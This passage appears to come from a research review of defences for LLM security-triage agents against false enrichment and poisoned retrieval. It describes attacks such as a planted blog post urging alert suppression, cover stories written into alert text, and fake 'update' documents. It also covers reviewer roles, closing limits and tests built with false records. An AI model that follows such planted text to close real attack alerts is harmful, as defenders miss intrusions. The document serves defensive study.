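Ordinary software can fill in every line, so the model does not have to remember to look up the lease or work out what it means. The rating applies only to this entry and this alert, since the inventory as a whole may be very accurate. The half-life formula gave the entry a reliability of 0.50, but the search results suggest that models respond more to a word than to a number. The software could therefore convert the figure to "Low" or "High" at a threshold the SOC sets. If the lease lookup fails, the software should report the failure on the fourth line instead of omitting the line. It should also label as a copy any ticket or alert tag that repeats the entry, so that the model does not treat it as further support.

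### Scoring the credibility of threat reports

A SOC can check its inventory against its own devices, but it usually can't check a public report about a new threat. Jia and colleagues instead estimate a report's credibility from the support it receives in other documents. Their score, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. It works in five steps:

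1. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar topics and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one builds on the earlier one. The software treats this rating as the strength of a citation from the later document to the earlier one.
2. The software calculates each document's authority from its citations, using the formula below.
3. It reduces the authority of documents older than a chosen period, by 1% of the score for each further month in the researchers' tests.
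4. It adds a score for the authors, based on the average authority of their earlier documents.
5. It rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

The formula in step 2 is:

A(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ A(e) × w(e, d) / W(e)

Here A(d) is the authority of document d, n is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. The sum covers every document e that cites d, w(e, d) is the strength of that citation, and W(e) is the total strength of all citations in e. A citation therefore counts for more if the citing document has high authority and cites few others.

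The system retrieves the passages most similar to the question, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest AuthRank. The model receives each passage's score and an instruction to prefer passages with high scores. Filtering by similarity first stops a prestigious but irrelevant document from crowding out a useful one.

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and passages, adding one to five false documents per question. It improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. MS MARCO does not include authors or dates, so this result reflects only the citation score.

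Their second test used about 300 excerpts on cyber threats and five questions about attacker groups, with ten false passages for each question. For one question, false passages linked the Russian group Cozy Bear to China. The highest-scoring of these got 0.31, while the Wikipedia article got 0.92. The model answered this question and three others correctly. For the remaining question, the search returned only false passages with low scores, and the model declined to answer.

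In another case, closer to alert triage, an attacker registers a domain for a future campaign and publishes a blog post saying that the domain is harmless and that analysts should suppress alerts about it. Without AuthRank, the model called the domain benign. With it, the post scored 0.05, and the model replied that it did not know whether the domain was malicious. In a SOC, that reply would send the alert to an analyst.

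AuthRank can also suppress the first honest report of a new threat, because that report has little support from other documents. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens. They also assume that the attacker does not know about the scoring, but an attacker who did could publish several documents that support each other. Five questions are too few to establish how reliable the method is on threat intelligence.

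AuthRank would also work poorly on a SOC's internal records. It would treat an old ticket that repeats the scanner label as a later document building on the inventory entry, which would raise the entry's authority. A row in the lease log would get no such increase, because no document cites it. The reduction for age would not make up for this, because at 1% a month a 14-month-old record keeps at least 86% of its score.

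### When to prefer newer evidence

Meng and colleagues recommend giving a model its evidence in chronological order, with a date on each item. When two claims conflict, the model should prefer the newer evidence unless it is clearly weaker, in which case the model should present both with their dates and explain the conflict. For reports that disagree about an attack, they recommend grouping passages by source or by claim and asking the model to summarise the disagreement. The model should then pick one account and justify it, or abstain and list the evidence that would settle the question.

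They tested these rules together with related ones. Some changed what the system retrieved and how it arranged the material, and others changed the model's instructions. The table shows how often each type of failure occurred, as a share of all cases:

| Failure and type of model | No remedy | Retrieval changes | Instruction changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated against recent evidence, general-purpose | 17.53% | 4.25% | 10.45% | 2.55% |
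| Outdated against recent evidence, specialised | 9.66% | 2.15% | 6.89% | 1.55% |
| Conflicting reports, general-purpose | 25.44% | 6.82% | 14.56% | 4.15% |
| Conflicting reports, specialised | 18.77% | 5.12% | 10.45% | 3.45% |

Changing the retrieved material reduced failures more than changing the instructions, which is a reason to have software date and sort a triage agent's records before the model reads them. The figures combine several changes, so the effect of preferring newer evidence alone is unknown. It is also unclear whether the rules caused new mistakes when the older source was right.

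Attackers can exploit a preference for newer evidence. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that RAG systems use to resolve conflicts among retrieved passages. These methods look mainly for contradictions. False documents that posed as updates, and so avoided contradicting accepted facts, misled the systems more often than earlier attacks did in most of the settings tested. A rule that favours recent evidence would probably make such documents even more persuasive. Wang and colleagues conclude that systems need to check where a document came from, whether its dates are true and whether it contradicts other sources.

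The two findings are compatible, because how far a date can be trusted depends on who sets it. A DHCP server timestamps each lease, and an outsider can't normally alter that timestamp, but whoever writes a public blog post can choose any date. A SOC could therefore apply the recency rule to timestamps from its own protected systems and verify any public "update". It should also check who edited a recent inventory entry, since an intruder with access to the inventory could create one.

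The exception for "clearly weaker" evidence needs similar care, because if the model decides which evidence is weaker, a false report that cites official-sounding sources may look strong. A list of trusted sources that the SOC keeps outside the model's input is harder to manipulate. The rule must also exclude leases that began after the alert.

### Instructions to verify

A security team can change a prompt without retraining a model or rebuilding its data. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the model to check tool results against its own knowledge and the task's requirements. "Verify" told it to use further tool calls to check results that seemed to conflict. "Disclose" told it to report conflicts and explain the basis of its answer.

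Each pair in the table gives accuracy when the tool returned correct results, then how often the model adopted false ones. A good instruction keeps the first figure high and lowers the second.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2%, 75.4% | 90.9%, 67.6% | 94.2%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1%, 39.0% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 66.4%, 38.0% |
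| Code executor | 99.8%, 40.2% | 100.0%, 31.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% | 99.9%, 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject correct information. In the matched comparison for search, it lowered accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points and adoption of false ones by 5.3 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only when more than about 38% of search results are false, and enrichment is rarely wrong that often. A SOC might still accept this if the errors avoided were mostly missed attacks, but in triage the model has little knowledge of its own to compare with a record about the local network.

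"Verify" did not significantly reduce accuracy with any of the tools, but its benefits varied by model. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false numbers from the code executor by 29.1 points but did not reduce its adoption of false search results. For GPT-OSS 20B, it cut adoption by 11.3 points with search and 18.5 points with the sub-agent. "Disclose" had little effect overall, and with the sub-agent it raised Muse Glimmer 30B's adoption rate by 11.5 points.

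The experiment probably understates the value of verification, because an agent that followed the instruction by calling the same tool again got more false evidence. A triage agent can instead check the inventory against the DHCP log, which is unlikely to contain the same error.

An instruction should therefore specify which check to make. Liu and Gao's code-review model refuted far more false assurances when they asked it to verify each claim than in ordinary reviews. But Canale's general warning to treat every alert field as untrusted did not stop models from accepting an attacker's excuses. For the scanner, an instruction such as "before using an inventory label to explain activity, find out which device held the address at the time" is more likely to work than "be sceptical of enrichment", though nobody has compared the two on alerts.

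### Training models to resist false results

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models on questions paired with artificial search results, some correct and some false. They tried four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce successful runs with correct results.
- Supervised fine-tuning with recovery added runs in which a model had resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave the models pairs of responses to the same false result and trained them to prefer the one that resisted it.
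- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false.

The table uses the same pairs of figures as the one on prompts and omits plain supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised, with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 92.8%, 83.1% | 90.7%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 78.4% | 92.1%, 80.6% |
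| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.5%, 68.8% | 85.6%, 78.6% | 93.8%, 67.4% | 94.7%, 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.5%, 67.2% | 91.9%, 71.6% | 95.2%, 66.1% | 95.5%, 68.1% |

DPO was the only one of the four methods that lowered adoption in all three models, and its best result was a drop of less than five points. Supervised training on successful runs lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on correct results by 11.0 points and raised its adoption of false ones by 12.1 points. Adding examples of resistance did not fix this. A fifth method, tested on a smaller Gemma model, increased adoption and reduced accuracy. The training sets may have been too small, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the scale they tested. Still, a SOC currently has no reason to expect fine-tuning on a few thousand examples to solve the problem.

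### Why faithfulness is the wrong target

Other training methods push models in the opposite direction, towards following supplied text more closely. They are meant for cases where models ignore a good document in favour of outdated memory, as they sometimes do. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several of these methods, including Context-DPO, which uses preference training to reward answers that stick to the context. One of the paper's tests, ConFiQA, pairs questions with passages that contain deliberately false statements, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage.

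On the ConFiQA questions with several false statements, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 22.5% of the time with no added method. Context-DPO raised this to 67.7%, and ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, to 87.7%. The increase helps when the passages are reliable, but when they are wrong, the model repeats false statements far more often.

Faithfulness to the context is useful only after something else has established which text is trustworthy. Decoding methods that amplify the context have the same limitation. A faithful model would be an advantage if ordinary software had already replaced the scanner's outdated label with the address's current holder.

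### Adjusting trust to each case

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also describes a conflict detection method that a SOC could use without the training that follows it. ProbeRAG splits the retrieved text into single statements and discards those that seem irrelevant to the question. It then passes each remaining statement through the model and records the model's internal state. A probe, a small classifier trained on such states, predicts whether the statement conflicts with what the model learned in training. The researchers found that statements that agree with the model's knowledge and statements that conflict with it produce two separable groups of states, although irrelevant text makes the groups harder to tell apart.

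ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements and fine-tunes the model to give them more attention, so the model learns to favour the text whether it is true or false. A SOC could instead send marked statements for checking. That would help with a false claim about well-known malware, but it would rarely catch the scanner entry, because the model has no memory of the address for the entry to contradict.

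Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, describe a system called TCR that lets the response vary. It calculates three numbers for each question:

- semantic similarity, or how closely the passage matches the topic of the question
- factual consistency, which is low when the passage covers the right topic but states conflicting facts
- self-answerability, an estimate of whether the model could answer without the passage

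Small trained components turn these numbers into extra input for the model. In the tests, the models replaced their own answer with the passage's in about 42% of cases when self-answerability was below 0.3, but in only 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory above 0.7 and examining the context otherwise.

TCR detected conflicts better than a prompt alone, with an F1 score of 84.3 against 71.2. When the researchers added irrelevant passages, TCR lost 7.2 points of accuracy and the prompt lost 18.4. Its effect on misleading passages is unclear. According to the paper's summary, TCR reduced the rate at which such passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. In the results table, however, the measure for this is marked as better when lower, yet it rises for every model and dataset, including from 19.5% to 61.9% for Llama 3 8B on one set of questions.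 The table may instead show the share of misleading passages that the model resisted, in which case TCR helped a great deal. Until the researchers clear this up, the result is weak evidence that TCR protects against false text.

The paper's error analysis applies to any conflict detector. If the detector rarely raises false alarms and the model answers as well after a warning as it does with clean text, the additional error rate is at most the share of wrong passages multiplied by the share of conflicts the detector misses. For example, if 10% of lookups return a wrong record and the detector misses 30% of the conflicts, errors rise by up to three percentage points. For a triage agent, the first priority is therefore to reduce missed conflicts.

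Self-answerability should be low on the scanner alert, so under the rule the model would examine the context. But the context contains both the inventory entry and the lease, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Meng and colleagues propose a check that needs no access to the model's internal states. Software changes details of a report that should not affect the conclusion, such as the victim's industry or the date, and runs each version through the model. If too few versions give the original answer, the software flags that answer as unstable. It can also combine the answers from all versions, giving less weight to uncertain ones. Combining answers improved the scores of all 15 models on every task. Among the tasks scored by F1, the largest gain was 0.115, on recognising false flags, which are clues that attackers plant to implicate someone else.

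The check needs different settings for triage. Dates may not matter when an analyst is deciding which group carried out an attack, but the scanner's entry is much weaker evidence at 14 months old than at one month. A model that accounted for this would change its verdict when the date changed, and the check would wrongly flag it as unstable. A SOC could vary the order of the records or the name of the machine instead.

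Steering gives more direct control. Lou and colleagues found a direction that moves a model between its memory and the supplied text, and steering along it still had some effect when they strengthened the evidence for the false answer. With the strongest false context, steering raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B gave the remembered answer from 17.1% to 47.9%. On the hardest questions, the share rose from 12.4% to 49.8%. But someone still has to choose whether to steer toward memory or the supplied text, and neither choice is right for every alert.

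Yang and colleagues used a direction more closely related to the problem, the average difference between a model's internal states after false and after correct results from the code executor. Adding it usually made models adopt false results less often. For Qwen3 30B, a small amount also improved accuracy when the result was false without reducing it when the result was correct. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer false numbers, but their accuracy did not improve similarly, since a model that rejects a wrong number still has to find the right one. At the strongest setting, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was right.

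Finding a comparable direction for triage would require pairs of alerts with identical logs and enrichment that is true in one and false in the other. Finding and using it would also require access to the model's internal states, which a SOC would have with an open model on its own machines but not with most commercial services.

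## Independent review, limits on closing alerts, and tests with false enrichment

The remedies above change what a model reads or how it is trained. A SOC can also take the final decision away from the model that investigated the alert, by giving that decision to a separate reviewer or by setting fixed rules for which alerts a model may close.

### How AIDA divides an investigation

On ALERT-BENCH, agents that reviewed their own work made more errors than they fixed. Tsegai and colleagues responded by building AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which splits an investigation between three language-model roles and a piece of ordinary software. All four share a ledger, a record of the case that they can add to but not overwrite. An investigation has five steps:

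1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and decides what evidence to look for.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records in the ledger whether it found records, found nothing or failed.
3. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict, cite the entries that support it and state its confidence.
4. The Adversary, a language model, receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if an entry contradicts the proposal, or if a specific missing record could change it. It cannot run searches.
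5. The Judge, also a language model, weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. Its prompt states that failing to find related attack events is not enough on its own to close an alert.

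For the seven mail logins described earlier, the Adversary objected to the Strategist's claim of an attack, and the Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the scanner alert, the Adversary could object that nobody had checked who held the address at the time, and the Judge could order a search for the lease. The Judge could instead accept the inventory entry as a harmless explanation. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because AIDA's only enrichment was a lookup of machine names.

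### Where AIDA's improvement came from

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, while each of the five earlier designs missed at least 40.4%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the others. Since 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, nearly all the extra escalations were justified. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals and was right every time. All 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so the Judge saved analysts work but did not rescue any attack. A smaller test, on 300 alerts of which 54 were attacks, removed the reviewing roles one at a time. The counts below are calculated from the published rates:

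| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system, so most of the drop in missed attacks probably came from better investigation. The Strategist is prompted to treat closing an alert as riskier than escalating it, and to try other searches when one finds little. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It got an empty search result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier designs.

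The test also suited AIDA's instructions. The Strategist's prompt includes a warning that in scans the alert's own text is often the only sign of an attack, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two web-scanning rules. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. AIDA caught 218 attack alerts with 12 false alarms, still slightly worse than escalating every alert from those two rules. It caught one of the five attack alerts that did not involve web scanning.

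A second recording from the same dataset family contained more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed the web-path alert described earlier because both the Adversary and the Judge accepted the Strategist's incomplete evidence. In the main test, every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never asked for further investigation. It might have needed to for the scanner alert if the Strategist had not looked up the lease.

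The results also depend on the underlying model. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, but the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts. With Llama 3.1 8B, extra rounds corrected 18 decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### How independent a reviewer needs to be

Evidence from outside security suggests that a fresh context does not help much by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviewers running the same model scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, which was not a significant difference. One review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two by the same model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come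 from a stronger reviewer. The evidence is weak because Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

Liu and Gao tested a narrower kind of review on their code auditors. They used a separate call to check each of the analysis tool's notes against the code, then told the auditing model which notes the check had refuted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for Qwen-Plus was half as large and not significant. Their best prompt change had gained 18 points on the original functions but failed on new ones.

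For the scanner alert, a similar check would use the lease log to determine whether the authorised scanner held the address when the alert fired. Software could do this without a model. A second model that reads only the inventory entry lacks the lease evidence and relies on the same outdated record as the first, even if its context is otherwise independent.

### Limits on what a model may close

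A SOC can also limit in advance what a model may do, whatever explanation the model gives. The rule that Canale tested, described earlier, lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. The rule recovered 6 of the 17 attack cases that Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had missed by closing every alert about them, but it added 4.6 false positives a day.

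Canale's complete pipeline applies the risk limit before it calls the model. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container. The model receives only the remaining alerts and needs a confidence of at least 0.9 to close one.

Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attack cases, of which the detection software found 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, which left 25 that depended on its verdicts:

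| Model at the end of the pipeline | False positives per day | Cases erased, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | none |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B, one round of supervised training | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B, two rounds of supervised training | 10.2 | 0 |

Only the risk limit constrained the three Qwen versions, because their stated confidence never varies. Removing the limits on closing alerts for Gemini 4 increased erased cases from zero to four and reduced false positives by 2.5 a day.

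Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed it attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Canale's detection software spreads risk from one account or machine to those connected with it, so an attack usually raises several alerts. The extra alerts also protected against an attacker who wrote cover stories into alert text. The attacker twice got the targeted alert closed but failed to hide any of the seven attacks.

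Zero erased cases out of 25 is compatible with a true erasure rate of up to about 13%. When Canale ran the pipeline on three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 erased four cases. Two of them involved attack types that Canale had held out when tuning the detection rules. The limits clearly reduce the damage a model can do but don't guarantee that it will erase no cases.

False enrichment could get past these limits, although Canale did not test this. The detection rules use the same device inventory as the model. If a rule made an exception for authorised scanners, an outdated entry would lower the alert's risk score and give the model a reason to close it. A SOC could calculate the risk score without such labels. It could also bar the model from closing an alert based on an inventory entry unless a log from the time of the alert confirms the entry. On the scanner alert, the lease would block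 the closure. This restriction is untested, and it would send more harmless alerts to analysts wherever lease records are missing.

### Reading the logs before the enrichment

Another option is to withhold the enrichment until the model has read the logs and given a provisional verdict. On the scanner alert, the model would first see the connections, the administrator logon and the new service, and would probably answer "needs review". It would also list what could explain the activity, such as a scanner holding the address at the time. It would then receive the inventory entry as a claim to check.

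No published experiment appears to have tested this order with language models on security alerts, so whether it reduces missed attacks is unknown. The closest evidence comes from web search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents the same search results but swapped the positions of a document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. This shifted nine models' answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Order seemed to matter less when the models received all the documents in full at the start.

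Reading the contrary evidence helped some models much more than others. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it also opened the right document, and in 43% of the trials in which it didn't. MiniMax's model adopted the wrong answer in 66% of 181 trials even after opening the right document. Reading the logs first might therefore work for some models but not others.

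Research on code review offers indirect support. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much*, removing the description attached to a code change recovered all the relevant detections lost to misleading descriptions. Liu and Gao also tried having the model commit to an answer before it sees the tool's notes, but they chose checking each note separately for their final test.

A SOC can't withhold enrichment permanently, since agents need it to recognise benign triggers. Logs-first reading could also cause the opposite error, if a model that first answers "needs review" keeps that answer after correct enrichment shows that the alert came from routine activity by a real scanner. A trial has to count both alerts wrongly closed and alerts wrongly kept for review.

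### A test with false enrichment

An organisation can use alerts whose outcomes it knows to measure how its own agent responds to false enrichment. These can include alerts from past incidents and authorised attack exercises, as well as harmless alerts that analysts have investigated. Alerts from the same incident are not independent cases, so the set should cover different attacks.

The logs stay identical in every run, and the agent can search them as usual. Only the enrichment changes, in four versions that correspond to GRACE's context states. For the scanner example, the set could include one alert in which an intruder controls the laptop and another in which a real scanner is at work:

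| Version | Enrichment when an intruder controls the laptop | Enrichment when a real scanner is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Laptop assigned to a sales employee | Authorised vulnerability scanner |
| Missing | No record found | No record found |
| False | Authorised vulnerability scanner | Laptop assigned to a sales employee |
| Mixed | Both records, from different systems | Both records, from different systems |

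The logs in every version include the lease, which names the right device, so the agent can always find the error. The true and false records should have the same format, length and date, or the test will also measure those differences. A later round can vary the date, the position of the records and the number of copies.

Comparing results across versions of the test helps locate the failure. An agent that errs with the false record but not with the mixed pair probably failed to look for contrary evidence. If it errs with both, it may be unable to weigh records it has already read. The test should also save the agent's searches, which show whether it looked up the lease.

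For each version, the organisation counts missed attacks and needless escalations, with "needs review" treated as an escalation. It needs both counts because, as Shahriar and colleagues found, context can simply make a model more or less willing to raise an alarm. It also counts overrides, the correct verdicts that the agent abandons when the enrichment is false. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a money-laundering study, suggests another useful measure. It tested whether a triage system given mildly conflicting or incomplete evidence listed what it did not know or invented the missing facts.

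### Working out the override rate

Suppose the agent correctly escalates 100 attack alerts when the enrichment is correct, and closes 30 of them when the software substitutes a false record. The override rate is 30 / 100, or 30%. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.30, n is 100 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.319 ± 0.092) / 1.038, or about 22 to 40%. With 6 overrides in 20 alerts, the rate would also be 30%, but the interval would be about 15 to 52%, too wide to compare two agents.

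The false record may not have caused all 30 changes. Liu and Gao found that rewording a prompt without changing its content also reversed many verdicts, and in one of Canale's experiments about 10% of verdicts changed regardless of the text under test. The organisation should therefore rerun the same 100 alerts with a correct record that has been reworded. If the agent closes 8 of them, the false record accounts for roughly 22 of the 30 closures.

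The alerts that the agent got wrong with correct enrichment also matter, because a false record can turn a wrong verdict into a right one by chance. Liu and Gao counted changes in both directions for 83 flawed functions. When false assurances replaced true notes, the DeepSeek model went from right to wrong on ten functions and from wrong to right on one. If the false notes had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

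False enrichment would make a live SOC miss a smaller share of attacks than the override rate, because most enrichment is correct. If 5% of attack alerts had a false reassuring record, a 30% override rate would add about 1.5 missed attacks per 100 that the agent would otherwise escalate.

An organisation can use the same alerts to test a defence, such as a separate reviewer, a closing rule or reading the logs first. It should test each defence on all four versions, because one that escalates everything would have an override rate of zero on attacks but be useless. If it tries several defences, it should choose the best on one set of alerts and confirm the result on another, because a change that works on the alerts used to develop it can fail on new ones, as Liu and Gao's best prompt did.
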